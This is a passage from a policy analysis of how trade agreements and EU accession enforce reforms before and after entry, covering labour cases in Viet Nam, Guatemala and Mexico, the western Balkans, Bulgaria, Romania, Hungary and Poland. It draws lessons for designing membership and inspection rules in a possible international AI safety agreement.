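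Kareem (2024), in *How do labour provisions in trade agreements affect decent work?*, compared 125 countries and found that EU agreements reduced violations in law, but that both EU and US agreements were followed by more violations in practice. Nobody has explained this convincingly. One possibility is that workers with new legal rights report abuses they would once have kept quiet about, in which case a rising count could be a good sign. The data covered only 2012 to 2015, so I would not rely on it heavily. An AI agreement could run into the same problem, since reported accidents might rise because a new reporting law was working.

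Some results are more encouraging. Dewan and Ronconi found that Latin American countries hired more labour inspectors and carried out more inspections after signing agreements with the United States. Ahmad and colleagues found that strong labour terms narrowed the wage gap between men and women, though wage data were missing for many countries. They also describe a 2020 study by Raess and Sari of 129 developing countries, in which pacts with joint bodies on union rights reduced violations in practice more in autocracies than in democracies. Strong sanctions showed no such benefit. This is one of the few findings directly about divergent states, and it suggests that members should fund regular contact between officials as well as write penalties into agreements.

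### Viet Nam's unions

Viet Nam shows what can happen when the reward for a reform disappears. The country had only one legal trade union organisation, the Viet Nam General Confederation of Labour, which the Communist Party leads. In February 2016, Viet Nam signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) with the United States and ten other countries, along with a separate labour plan with the United States.

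The plan split the reform into two stages. Before the pact took effect between the two countries, Viet Nam had to let workers form a union at their own workplace without the Confederation's permission. These unions had to be free to elect their leaders, control their money, bargain and strike. Viet Nam then had five years to let them join together across workplaces. If it did not, the United States could withhold the remaining tariff cuts. Linked unions would have been a bigger political threat than scattered ones, so it made sense to reserve part of the reward for that stage.

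The plan lapsed untested when President Trump withdrew the United States from the TPP in January 2017, before Viet Nam had changed its law. The remaining 11 countries kept the labour chapter when they turned the pact into the CPTPP, which took effect for Viet Nam in January 2019. In side letters, the other members agreed not to suspend trade benefits over Viet Nam's labour duties for three years, or over union freedom for five. Viet Nam no longer had to make the reform before entry, and until 2024 members could not punish it for failing to make it.

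Viet Nam's legislature nonetheless adopted a new labour code in November 2019, in force from January 2021. Article 170 allows workers to set up representative organisations outside the Confederation. The timing fits Kim's argument, because the European Parliament was due to vote on a separate EU trade agreement a few months later. But EU pressure does not fully explain the reform, because many strikes already took place without any union, which gave Viet Nam's leaders their own reasons to want a better channel for disputes.

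The code left the registration rules to a government decree. By mid-2025 the government had not issued the decree, and no independent organisation had registered. Viet Nam had also not ratified the ILO convention on freedom of association, which it had told the EU it planned to do by 2023. The reform therefore met the adoption test but still failed the application test four and a half years after the code took effect. Viet Nam had similarly used a decree during its WTO talks, when members wanted a list of investment restrictions written into the law itself.

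A better entry condition would have named the decree and required at least one organisation to register under it. Officials could have staged a registration with a friendly group, so members would also have needed to speak to the workers. Even so, the condition would have revealed that the decree was missing while members could still refuse entry.

### Nine years over Guatemala

The case against Guatemala is the standard example of how enforcement after entry can fail. In April 2008 American and Guatemalan unions complained to the US government that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws as required by its trade agreement with the United States, the Dominican Republic and other Central American countries. The United States requested formal consultations in 2010 and an arbitration panel in 2011. It then paused the case while Guatemala tried to carry out an 18-point plan, and resumed it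 in 2014. The panel ruled for Guatemala in June 2017. No other labour complaint under a US trade agreement of this kind had reached a panel.

The United States lost its case against Guatemala even though the panel found that Guatemalan authorities had failed to enforce court orders protecting 74 workers at eight workplaces. The agreement forbade only a "sustained or recurring" failure to enforce the law "in a manner affecting trade". The panel interpreted the trade requirement to mean that the failure must give an employer a competitive advantage. It found that the United States had shown this in only one instance, which wasn't a recurring failure.

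Suppose a factory fires union organisers and ignores a court order to take them back. Workers and court records can prove the dismissals, but proving that the factory's exports became more competitive requires cost and price data that the factory controls. Negotiators added the trade condition to keep labour disputes within a trade agreement, but it ended up protecting the conduct they wanted to stop.

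Drafters of an AI agreement could easily make the same mistake. A member that had to show that a skipped safety test increased the risk of catastrophe would rarely win, because experts disagree about how much any single test reduces that risk. The agreement should make skipping the test a breach in itself. The later United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) made a similar correction by requiring the accused country to prove that a labour breach did not affect trade.

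### Complaints about one factory

The USMCA combined reform before it took effect with faster enforcement afterwards. According to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service brief, an annex committed Mexico to enact labour reforms. Under the annex, the agreement might not take effect until Mexico had legislated. Mexico passed the law in May 2019, 14 months before the agreement began. The law gave workers a secret vote on their union contracts, many of which employers had signed with unions the workers had never chosen. By the May 2023 deadline, workers had approved about 30,000 of an estimated 139,000 contracts, and the rest lapsed.

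The rapid response mechanism deals with individual factories, so other Mexican exporters are unaffected. Workers or unions can complain that a factory in Mexico has denied them the right to organise or bargain. If US officials find enough evidence, they ask Mexico to review the case within 45 days. Meanwhile, the United States can delay the final settlement of customs duties on that factory's goods, which creates immediate uncertainty for the company. If the problem continues, the factory can lose its tariff benefits, and repeat offenders can lose access to the US market.

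The first case concerned General Motors' plant in Silao. In April 2021 Mexican officials stopped a vote on the union contract because of irregularities, and the United States invoked the mechanism in May. Workers rejected the contract in a new vote that August, chose an independent union in February 2022 and won an 8.5% pay rise that May. The process took about a year, compared with nine years for Guatemala.

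By the end of 2024 the United States had used the mechanism about 30 times, and most cases had ended with agreed remedies such as new elections, reinstatement or back pay. These changes at particular factories are stronger evidence that labour rules are being applied than a country's score on an index. But complaints come from places where workers are organised enough to make them, and no good study has compared these factories with similar ones that faced no complaint. Ahmad and colleagues cite De La Cruz's analysis of two cases, which concluded that factories breaking the rules faced a substantial risk of losing the US market. This is some evidence that the threat is serious, but little evidence of how it affects factories that faced no complaint.

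The mechanism has other limits. In April 2024 a panel ruled that it had no jurisdiction over a US complaint about the San Martín mine, where a strike had begun in 2007. The mechanism is also much harder to use against American workplaces, since Mexico can complain only about those already under an order from the US labour board. Qin's objection to special rules for China in the WTO applies here too.

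### Entry to the CPTPP

The CPTPP relies on judging applicants before they join, under the Auckland principles described earlier. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada criticised an earlier version of these principles as unhelpful, because every applicant will say it is prepared. The test of past conduct is harder to fake. The CPTPP (2024) ministers' statement words it as a "demonstrated pattern" of complying with trade commitments. But past conduct shows little about subjects on which an applicant has never made a commitment, and most applicants to an AI agreement would have made none on AI.

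The United Kingdom is the only country to have joined since the pact began. It applied in February 2021, signed in July 2023 and became a member in December 2024. Parliament had to change some rules on public procurement, product testing and intellectual property, but Britain already had an open economy and independent unions. So its entry showed that the procedure worked, but hardly tested whether it could change a state whose rules differed widely.

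China and Taiwan applied to join the CPTPP within a week of each other in September 2021, and both are still waiting. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that members could not agree to open a working group for Taiwan, even as they began talks with Costa Rica, which had applied almost a year later. In November 2025 the members found Uruguay, the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines and Indonesia to be in line with their principles, and immediately opened talks with Uruguay. Focus Taiwan noted that their statement mentioned neither China nor Taiwan. On 27 November 2026 the members agreed to open talks with the Emirates, the Philippines and Indonesia (Tuoi Tre News, *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines*, 2026). The United Kingdom will chair the talks with the Philippines (Business Quarter, *Britain leads Philippine CPTPP accession talks*, 2026).

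Neither China nor Taiwan can tell from this which reforms would get it in. Members have doubts about China's readiness and WTO record, while Beijing opposes Taiwan's membership whatever Taiwan's trade rules are. As with the Council of Europe convention, a single objection can keep an applicant out. China has tested some stricter trade rules in selected free-trade zones since 2023, so a distant prospect of entry may have some effect. But a government is unlikely to take on powerful domestic interests without better odds of admission.

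Members can also demand more of applicants than of one another. Viet Nam chaired the CPTPP in 2026, the year the group opened three new accessions, citing high standards. China would have to accept the same labour chapter, and could reasonably ask why independent unions were urgent for an applicant when Viet Nam, already a member, had gone so long without them.

### What to prove before entry

Members should ask for proof of everything an applicant can complete before entry, while they can still refuse to admit it. That includes the law, the decrees under it, the repeal of conflicting rules, and a funded office with the power to act. They should also ask the applicant to use the new rules at least once, since a single test would have exposed the gap in Viet Nam's labour code.

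Some duties matter most when they are inconvenient to keep, and no trial can reproduce those conditions. The table applies the distinction to AI by inference from the labour cases.

| Duty | Proof before entry | What only later conduct can show |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | A law, its decrees, and an office that has handled a report | Whether the office pursues a developer the government favours |
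| Admit inspectors | A completed visit to a site the members chose | Whether inspectors get in when there is something to hide |
| Protect whistleblowers | Repeal of conflicting secrecy rules and a working channel for reports | Whether someone who makes a damaging report keeps their job |
| Get approval for large training runs | A list of large data centres and a trial of the approval procedure | Whether developers wait for approval when they are behind a rival |

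For the last column, members need a procedure more like Mexico's than Guatemala's. They could set short deadlines for reviewing a complaint about a particular data centre, and withhold its new chips or rented computing power until the review ends. The EU has found that members have less leverage once a state has joined, so they could also keep some benefits for later stages, as the American plan for Viet Nam would have done.

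Penalising individual companies would be harder under an AI agreement than it was in Mexico. The United States can penalise one factory while thousands of other Mexican exporters carry on, which makes the penalty easier for Mexico's government to accept. A country with a single frontier developer may see a penalty on that company as an attack on the whole country. Its government would then probably defend the developer instead of investigating it, so members should agree on the penalties, and who can impose them, before the country joins.

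## Linking rewards to reforms before entry: candidates for the EU

Viet Nam's first plan for independent unions lapsed when the United States withdrew the reward for it. The EU's candidates in the western Balkans have faced a slower version of the same problem. In 2003 the EU confirmed that these countries could one day join, but only Croatia has joined, and the other governments have had to guess whether difficult reforms would ever lead to membership.

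### The external incentives model

The political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier treat a candidate's reforms as one side of a bargain. In *Governance by Conditionality* (2004) they drew on case studies of many policy areas in central and eastern Europe, and found that the adoption of EU rules depended on how credible the EU's conditions were and how much the rules cost at home. They call this the external incentives model. They set it out in words, but its core fits on one line:

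credibility × reward > domestic cost of adoption

Suppose a government values membership of an AI safety agreement at 10. To join, it must open a military laboratory to inspectors, and it puts the harm from lost secrecy and quarrels with its generals at 4. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that members will admit it after the reform, the expected reward is 8, so it opens the laboratory. If it thinks the chance is 30%, the expected reward is 3, so it keeps inspectors out, even though the reward and the reform are the same in both cases.

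This version assumes that a government gets nothing if it refuses to reform. Often it has some chance of entry anyway, and then only the difference counts:

(chance of entry with reform − chance without it) × reward > domestic cost

| What the government believes | Chance with reform | Chance without | Expected gain from reform | Reforms at a cost of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members will keep their word | 80% | 0% | 8 | Yes |
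| Members may never admit anyone | 30% | 0% | 3 | No |
| Members may well admit it regardless | 80% | 50% | 3 | No |
| Members will keep their word, but in eight years | 80% | 0% | about 3.4 | No |

The last row assumes that each year of delay takes 10% off the value of the reward. Politicians who face an election in two years may discount it much more steeply.

Credibility therefore requires both a believable promise and a believable threat, which are hard to combine. In a later review, *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2017), Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier point out that an organisation with little need of an applicant can credibly threaten to exclude it, but the applicant then has reason to doubt that members will admit it. As talks go on and members invest in preparing the applicant, the promise becomes more believable and the threat less so.

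Clear conditions help because a government that knows exactly what to do is less likely to delay, do too little or pass the wrong law. Members also need to say which conditions are essential, since a government with a list of 200 demands will start with the easiest ones.

The cost side of the inequality is mostly political. A reform may lose the government an election or a coalition partner, or hurt people who can block it, whom political scientists call veto players. If the generals in the example could bring down the government, the cost might be 9, and even an 80% chance of entry would not be enough. Some governments are willing but lack the money or trained officials to carry out the reform. Others already want it, so their cost may be close to zero.

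Two rival explanations give outside rewards a smaller role. One is persuasion, in which officials adopt a rule because they have come to think it right. The other is domestic demand, in which a government copies an EU rule to solve its own problem, or voters want honest courts regardless of what the EU offers. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that these mattered mostly for rules that the EU had not made a condition of entry. If either was the main reason candidates adopted the required rules, reform should not slow when the EU's promise of membership weakens.

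A sceptic could object, with some justification, that nobody can observe the value of the reward or the cost of the reform, so the inequality can fit almost any outcome after the fact. *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2019), the published version of the review, concedes that the model's conditions are highly abstract and need more detail before anyone can test them well. The most useful evidence comes from single countries where credibility changed and little else did.

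### Central and eastern Europe before entry

Eight former communist countries joined the EU in 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007. According to Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, these countries adopted EU rules only selectively until the EU offered them membership. The conditions for membership then became the main driver of reform. Whether countries adopted policy rules, such as those of the single market, depended on how clear and credible the EU's conditions were. Domestic costs mattered mainly for the democratic conditions, because those could threaten a government's hold on power.

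In the best-known case, Slovakia, meeting the EU's political conditions would have required Vladimír Mečiar's government to give up methods that helped keep it in office. It did not do so, and in 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first group of countries it invited to negotiate. Mečiar lost power after the 1998 election, the next government quickly met the conditions, and Slovakia joined in 2004, at the same time as the first group. The threat of exclusion did not change Mečiar's behavior, though it may have helped the opposition.

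This was an easy test for the model in some respects. Most of these governments wanted democracy and a market economy before the EU asked for them, and their countries started much closer to EU standards than the western Balkans later did, so the selection effect is a serious worry. The faster pace of reform after the offer of membership is better evidence than the final result, because countries that would have reformed anyway had no obvious reason to speed up at that moment. Even so, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier thought much of the adoption of EU rules was superficial and doubted it would survive entry.

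### The western Balkans and Turkey

The EU offered the later candidates the same reward. Its threat to exclude them was also at least as credible as before, since the EU accounted for almost 75% of the western Balkans' trade while the region supplied about 1% of the EU's imports. But its promise to admit them had become less credible. By late 2015, 51% of people in the EU opposed further enlargement, and the Commission's president had announced that no country would join during his 2014–2019 term.

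The country now called North Macedonia comes closest to a controlled test. It became a candidate in 2005 and passed many laws to match the EU's, and the Commission repeatedly recommended starting negotiations. From 2009 Greece blocked them because it objected to the name "Macedonia", which is also the name of a Greek region. Reform slowed from 2010. It picked up briefly in 2012 and 2013, when a new dialogue seemed likely to settle the dispute, and then slowed again. Meanwhile the government tightened its control of the state, as a wiretapping scandal revealed in 2015.

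Turkey followed a similar path. It reformed after becoming a candidate in 1999 and began negotiations in 2005. But more than half of the EU's public opposed its entry even if it met the conditions, and vetoes, mostly from Cyprus and France, eventually froze about half of the negotiating chapters. Reform continued only where it suited the government, and after 2010 Turkey moved away from EU standards. However, the governing party's domestic incentives had also changed. It gained at first from reforms that weakened the old military and judicial establishment, but had less use for them once it controlled the state.

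Candidates still made painful concessions when a reward was close and certain. Croatia cooperated with the war crimes tribunal over General Ante Gotovina when the EU made this a condition for starting negotiations. Serbia entered talks with Kosovo in 2011 after the EU said that refusing would block its progress toward membership, and the Commission promptly recommended it for candidate status. Visa-free travel, which ordinary voters could use, also worked well as a reward.

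Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier concluded from this evidence that credibility was the crucial condition. Their review relies entirely on existing studies and on Freedom House and World Bank scores up to 2015 or 2016. They also report that the promise of membership was weaker in the western Balkans than in eastern Europe and the reforms were harder for governments to adopt, so comparing the two regions can't separate the effects of these differences. Changes within single countries, particularly North Macedonia, support their conclusion better, but there are only a few such cases.

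### Laws without the conduct

The European Court of Auditors' *EU support for the rule of law in the Western Balkans*, published in 2022, is the most detailed account of surface compliance among current candidates. The auditors looked at the roughly €700 million that the EU set aside for the rule of law in the six remaining countries from 2014 to 2020. They found that the money had improved legislation and court efficiency but had "little overall impact" on fundamental reforms.

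Of the 13 completed projects checked, ten had delivered all or most of what was planned, such as training courses and expert advice. The intended results could be confirmed in only five, partly because reporting was poor. A government can also welcome help to speed up its courts without wanting them to be independent. In Serbia, a project helped the lower courts cut their backlog by about 940,000 cases, while judges were asking to withdraw from cases involving local politicians, citing pressure on themselves and their families.

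In Montenegro, a reform passed into law but failed in practice. The law limited court presidents to two terms, but the Judicial Council, which appoints them, gave seven a third consecutive term. A member state that checked only the legislation would have recorded a success. Members of the judiciary blocked the reform, though an outsider might have expected them to support it. Member states could have caught this by asking when each court president had to leave and checking that somebody new took over.

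In the model, a law may cost a government 1 while the conduct behind it costs 4. If members give the reward for the law alone, the government has little reason to change its conduct. Richter and Wunsch make a harsher argument in *Money, Power, Glory*, that EU conditions helped powerful groups in the western Balkans capture the state. They explain in a 2019 summary for the LSE that rapid market reform without proper laws enriched a small elite, pressure from the EU left little room for debate or scrutiny at home, and meetings with EU leaders made the rulers look respectable. The first two effects are hard to separate from what post-communist politics would have produced anyway. The third is easier to avoid, since members do not have to praise a government that has only passed a law.

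Independent measures also show little general improvement. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, asks several experts on each country to rate its institutions and combines their answers into scores from 0 to 1. The approximate figures below come from charts in Toompere (2026), *The effects of EU enlargement policies on democratic outcomes*, a bachelor's thesis cited here only for the V-Dem scores it reproduces.

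| V-Dem score, 2015 to 2024 | Montenegro | Albania | Serbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of law (higher is better) | 0.70–0.75 throughout | 0.55, rising to 0.65 in 2022, then slightly lower | 0.55, falling towards 0.40 |
| Freedom of expression (higher is better) | 0.78 to 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.50 |
| Political corruption (higher is worse) | about 0.50 throughout | 0.80, improving to 0.60 in 2022, then worse | 0.65 to nearly 0.80 |

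Serbia is the clearest mismatch. It began negotiations in 2014, and in 2020 the Commission was very critical of it but still judged its progress on the rule of law to be in balance with the rest of the talks. In 2022 Serbia adopted the constitutional changes the EU wanted, which were meant to protect judges from politicians. Yet in November 2026 the Commission reported no progress on judicial reform over the past year and much stronger political pressure on courts and prosecutors, according to *EK objavila izveštaj o stanju u Srbiji do septembra* (2026). It also warned of the risk of a "captured state", according to Tuhina's *Godišnji izveštaj o napretku Srbije donosi loše ocene iz Brisela*.

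V-Dem relies on expert judgement, so small changes in its scores may mean nothing. The Commission grades 33 chapters, many on subjects that V-Dem does not measure, such as food safety. A country can therefore improve on one scale and decline on the other without either scale being wrong.

Albania is a partial exception to this pattern. After a constitutional amendment in 2016, it re-examined more than 800 judges and prosecutors with EU support, and its rule of law and corruption scores improved for several years. The auditors credit domestic political will. But the process was slow and added to the backlog of cases. The share of Albanians who expected the reforms to do good fell from 71% in 2016 to 53% in 2019, so real reform can be less popular than superficial reform, at least for a while.

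### The 2020 method

In 2020 the EU began grouping the chapters of its accession talks into clusters, and put courts, fundamental rights, public administration and economic criteria into one called "fundamentals". Talks on this cluster open first and close last, and a candidate must make enough progress on it before other clusters can open. Members can also reverse rewards by pausing talks, reopening closed chapters or cutting funds.

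Less of this was new than the announcement suggested. The two chapters on courts and rights already opened early and closed last, and the EU already had a "balance clause" that let members halt other chapters if those two fell behind. The auditors found that the clause prompted a response whenever members applied it. When members declined to open a new chapter with Serbia in 2020, Serbia's president and new government quickly tried to get the process moving. Serbia's diplomacy changed, but its rule of law score did not recover.

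The auditors considered the new method too recent to judge, but the Commission's ratings for 2026 give a first impression. European Western Balkans' *Montenegro and Albania make strong progress, while others stagnate* (2026) converts the Commission's five levels of preparation into numbers from 1 to 5 and averages them across the chapters.

| Country | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | 3.45 | 3.98 |
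| Albania | 2.80 | 3.31 |
| Serbia | little change | 3.13 |
| North Macedonia | little change | 3.13 |
| Kosovo | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The two countries closest to entry improved most, as the model predicts. But the method can't be the whole explanation, since Serbia negotiated under the same rules and stagnated. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had also made the EU keener to expand, which made its promise of membership more credible independently of the method. Even so, CER's *Enlargement and the rule of law* found in late 2024 that most candidates had made little headway since the EU revived enlargement.

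The ratings may be generous. European Western Balkans' *European Commission country reports need more consistency in assessing democratic institutions* (2023) says that some member states distrust the Commission's reports because they find them too optimistic, and send their own missions to check. A half-point rise in one year would be more convincing if an independent measure also showed it.

Serbia also tested whether rewards are reversible. In 2026 the Commission found that Serbia had gone backwards in four areas. Oslobođenje's *Šta pokazuje negativni i 'nikad nebitniji' izveštaj Evropske komisije o Srbiji* (2026) points out that these included education and culture, although the EU had already closed the negotiating chapter on them. The messages from Brussels were still very optimistic, probably in part because the government responsible had just lost office. A list backed by the student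 protest movement won the October 2026 election, according to The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026), and reopening the chapter would have punished the new government for its predecessor's backsliding.

Serbia's best chance of reform in a decade thus came from domestic demand, with EU conditions playing at most a secondary role. This supports the rival explanation. It is too early to know what the new government will do, and it may hold a referendum on EU membership.

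### Unrelated demands and strategic admission

Because the member states must agree unanimously, any one of them can add its own conditions. North Macedonia made a difficult concession to Greece in 2019 by changing its name, but Bulgaria then blocked the start of negotiations over disputes about history and language. No court reform could have removed either obstacle. Even Montenegro, the front-runner, may face a similar one. The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package to include four accession roadmaps* (2026) reports that Spain's campaign for EU recognition of its regional languages could complicate Montenegro's accession.

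Members can also do damage by disagreeing with their own assessor. In April 2018 the Commission recommended opening talks with Albania without further conditions, but two months later the member states set conditions in five areas. The Commission reported significant progress in May 2019, but the members put off a decision twice more before agreeing to open talks in March 2020. BTA's *Brussels Presents Assessment Reports on EU Enlargement Countries* records that in 2025 the Commission found Ukraine had met the conditions for opening three clusters. Hungary was still blocking them at the time.

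An AI agreement could limit this by letting members object to an applicant only on grounds listed in the published conditions. A technical body would report whether the applicant had met them, and its finding would stand unless a large majority of members voted to reject it. A government could still present a border dispute as a concern about laboratory security, but it would have to persuade enough other members to reject the finding. Some states may refuse to join an agreement that could admit an enemy over their objection.

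Admitting states for strategic reasons causes the opposite problem, because it makes the threat of exclusion hard to believe. The Commission now calls enlargement a "strategic investment" in peace and security in its *Questions and answers on the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026). BiEPAG's *From Norms to Noise* (2025) criticizes a growing gap between EU leaders' praise for western Balkan governments and the critical findings of the Commission's own reports. A government that hears the praise may conclude that the EU wants stability more than honest courts. It can also hint that it might turn to Russia or China if the terms are too strict.

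In November 2026 the Commission proposed roadmaps to entry for Albania, Moldova, Montenegro and Ukraine, with conditions and indicative timelines. A timeline strengthens the promise of membership, but it weakens the threat of withholding it if candidates think the EU will keep to the date whatever they do. The date therefore has to depend on whether they meet the conditions. Montenegro's talks could end as early as December 2026, according to Tuhina in *Paket proširenja EU*, and members are already discussing safeguards for after it joins.

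Members of an AI agreement would face this problem most acutely with a state that hosts a leading developer. The state would know how badly they wanted it to join, which puts it in the third row of the table above, where even a large reward produces no reform. Threatening to exclude such a state entirely would probably not work. Members could more credibly threaten to withhold a single shipment of chips, or a block of rented computing time, until inspectors had completed a particular visit. The EU got its most painful concessions from Croatia and Serbia in a similar way, by tying a specific demand to a reward that was only months away.

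## Keeping reforms in place after entry: newer EU members

The external incentives model implies that reform should slow or reverse once a country has joined, because the main incentive for it is gone. The EU has no procedure for expelling a member, and its other sanctions are much weaker than refusing entry. The countries that joined from 2004 onwards provide the best test of this prediction, which was mostly wrong about compliance with ordinary EU law but much more accurate about reforms to courts and anti-corruption measures.

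### Infringement records after 2004

When the European Commission thinks a member has broken EU law, it opens an infringement case. If the government's first reply does not satisfy the Commission, it issues a "reasoned opinion", which sets out the breach and a deadline. It can then refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. Cases cover laws that a member adopts late, adopts wrongly or fails to apply properly.

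*After conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2008) used these cases to test whether compliance fell after entry. It found that almost all the new members outperformed almost all the old ones during their first four years. *Compliance after Conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2016) extended the count to the end of 2010, combining reasoned opinions and court referrals, and found the same pattern. The Czech Republic and Poland trailed the other newcomers but still did better than the average old member. The count leaves out 2004 because cases take time to build up, so including that year would have made the newcomers look better simply because they were new.

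The new members complied better than the older ones, although most theories of compliance predict the opposite. The new members were poorer, had weaker administrations, and had to adapt planned economies to rules they had no part in writing. Sedelmeier reports that descriptive statistics do not support explaining their compliance by work done before entry or by fear of the safeguard clause in their accession treaty, which lasted three years.

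He credits two effects of the entry process. First, candidates had to adopt thousands of EU rules in a few years, so they built special units at the centre of government to track each commitment and check draft laws. Other researchers called these units "islands of excellence" in otherwise weak administrations. Some governments shrank them after entry, but the units that survived kept working. The second effect was on attitudes. The Commission's annual reports had ranked the candidates against each other for years, and officials came to associate compliance with being a good member. This should only matter to governments that like the EU and want to be good members.

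To test this, Sedelmeier scored each country on how far it belonged to groups such as "states with strong EU coordination", and looked for combinations of conditions that the compliant countries shared. He analysed the ten new members and the 15 old members separately. Administrative capacity and attitudes to the EU worked differently in the two groups, as his explanation requires. But with only ten new members, several explanations can fit the same pattern. All ten had also gone through the entry process, so nobody can compare them with similar countries that joined without it.

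The special units are the easier part for another agreement to copy. If an applicant to an AI safety agreement had to set up an office to track every treaty duty, members could check before entry that the office had staff and a budget, and could ask for the same figures every year afterwards. But some of the candidates got through the work by letting ministers bypass parliament, and encouraging that is hard to reconcile with asking a country to strengthen the limits on its government.

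### Laws that nobody applies

An infringement count includes only the breaches the Commission finds out about and decides to pursue. Gateva (2010), in *Post-Accession Conditionality*, points out that the EU relies heavily on private complaints to detect breaches. Suppose one country has 100 breaches and people report 30 of them, while another has 200 and people report 20. The second country would have the better record even though it has twice as many breaches. Complaints are probably rarest where unions and campaign groups are weak and courts are slow, which describes several of the countries that joined in 2004.

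In *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (2008), Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib examined how the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia carried out EU rules on working time and equal treatment at work. All four had largely written the rules into national law, but labour inspectorates were short of staff, few workers went to court, and unions were too weak to sue on their behalf. Falkner and Treib placed the four in a "world of dead letters", where parliaments pass laws that have little effect in workplaces.

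They put Ireland and Italy in the same group, so the problem is not limited to new or post-communist members. Their finding does mean that Sedelmeier's figures are mainly evidence on the adoption test, since they count only the failures of application that came to light. The fairest reading is that the new members did not fall behind the old ones after entry, and that both groups may have applied less of the law than their records suggest. The evidence, from four countries and a few labour rules, is too limited to show how much less.

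### Who can undo a reform

A reform is more likely to last if a government needs someone else's consent to undo it. In *Is europeanisation through conditionality sustainable?*, Sedelmeier (2012) studied the gender equality institutions of five new EU members. An institution survived without help if the government of the day supported it, but if the government had turned against it, its survival depended on whether veto players, whose consent was needed for change, could protect it.

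People who can obstruct a reform before entry can also stop the next government from reversing it afterwards. For example, a coalition partner who delayed an equality office for two years might later stop a new government from abolishing it.

The study also found that if a country joined without making a reform, veto players could keep it from being made later, and it seemed easier to undo an earlier reform than to make up for a missing one. This strengthens the case for making difficult changes before entry, and it makes their legal form important. If an applicant sets up an AI incident office by ministerial order, the next minister can close it with another order. A hostile government has more people to persuade if the office rests on a statute that two chambers of parliament must agree to repeal, or if its director has a fixed term.

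Five equality institutions are a small sample and a fairly easy test of whether reforms last after entry. A government that dislikes an equality office can ignore it at little risk. It has much stronger reasons to attack a court that can strike down its laws or a prosecutor who can put its ministers in prison, and it may try to remove the veto players first.

### Monitoring Bulgaria and Romania

Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU on 1 January 2007 with judicial and anti-corruption reforms unfinished. The EU could have used a safeguard clause to postpone their entry by a year, but it set up the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM) instead. The CVM gave each country its own benchmarks on judicial reform and corruption, and Bulgaria's also covered organised crime. The Commission reported on progress about every six months.

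The two countries were capable of adopting EU law. In 2008 Bulgaria became the first member to have no EU single-market laws overdue for adoption. Yet the CVM reports described slow reform and few results year after year. Gateva interviewed more than 80 officials and politicians in Brussels in 2009, and almost all agreed that progress on the benchmarks had been slower and harder than expected. The same governments and civil servants handled both single-market law and the benchmarks in the same years, so general weakness of the state cannot easily explain why the countries did so much better on single-market law.

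Gateva explains this mostly through incentives. A candidate moves through stages, and each stage is a reward that the EU can withhold. A member has no further stage to reach, so the EU can only threaten it, and the threats here were "toothless". The Commission could in principle invoke the safeguard clauses, under which other members could, for instance, stop recognising Bulgarian or Romanian court judgments. That would have hurt people relying on those judgments in divorce or debt cases more than it hurt ministers. The clauses expired at the start of 2010, and the reports continued without any threat of sanctions.

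The benchmarks also lacked a firm basis in EU law, and the older members had never agreed on how to organise judges and prosecutors. Both governments could fairly say that the EU was judging them by standards it did not apply to anyone else.

The Commission and other members also put pressure on Bulgaria and Romania outside the mechanism. In 2008 the Commission froze several hundred million euros of Bulgaria's funding over fraud and mismanagement, and Bulgaria permanently lost €220 million of it. From 2011 the Netherlands and others refused to let the two countries into the Schengen area, which has no routine checks at its internal borders, until the mechanism's reports improved. Schengen membership was a real reward, but members had not agreed on what would earn it. By late 2022 Austria was blocking both countries over migration, which court reforms could not fix. They became full members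 of the area only in January 2025.

Romania came closest to lasting reform. Its anti-corruption prosecutors secured convictions against senior politicians, including a former prime minister. In January 2017 a new government issued an emergency decree that would have decriminalised some abuses of office, but withdrew it within days after hundreds of thousands of people protested. The following year it removed the chief anti-corruption prosecutor, and the Commission reported that Romania had gone backwards. Gateva cites research suggesting that the CVM had more effect on public opinion and civil society than on governments. The protests are consistent with this, although Romanians also had their own reasons to be angry.

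The Commission concluded in October 2019 that Bulgaria had made enough progress. Large protests against corruption began there the following summer. The Commission reached the same conclusion on Romania in November 2022 and formally closed both mechanisms in September 2023, more than 16 years after they started. Both countries now come under the annual rule of law report that covers every member. An open-ended mechanism can end because its members are tired of it, and it's hard to tell from outside whether that happened here.

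### Hungary and Poland

Nobody monitored Hungary and Poland in this way, because at entry neither seemed to need it. Their safeguard clauses expired in 2007. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament with about 53% of the vote, and could then change the constitution alone. Fidesz removed what Sedelmeier calls the veto players. It changed how parliament nominated constitutional judges so that opposition support was no longer needed, cut the constitutional court's powers over budget laws, and passed a new constitution.

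Hungary also cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which pushed out more than 200 of them, including many court presidents. The Commission had no rule against a government taking control of its courts, so it brought a case for age discrimination. It won in November 2012 and Hungary changed the law, so an infringement database would count the case as a success. But by then the government had filled most of the senior posts, and few of the former court presidents got theirs back.

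Poland's Law and Justice party took office in late 2015 without the votes to change the constitution, and worked around it. The president refused to swear in three properly elected constitutional judges, and the party put its own choices in their place. In 2017 parliament gave itself control over most appointments to the council that nominates judges. In 2018 it lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges, as Hungary had done for its judges. This time the Court of Justice issued an interim order in October 2018, months before its final judgment, and Poland reinstated the judges before the end of the year. The two cases were alike in most respects, so the interim order is the most likely reason for the different result.

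#### Suspending votes

The EU's treaties allow it to suspend a member's voting rights under Article 7, which sets out two procedures. In the first, four-fifths of the members can declare a "clear risk" of a serious breach of the EU's values, which carries no penalty. In the second, all the other members must agree that a serious and persistent breach exists, and a qualified majority can then suspend the member's voting rights.

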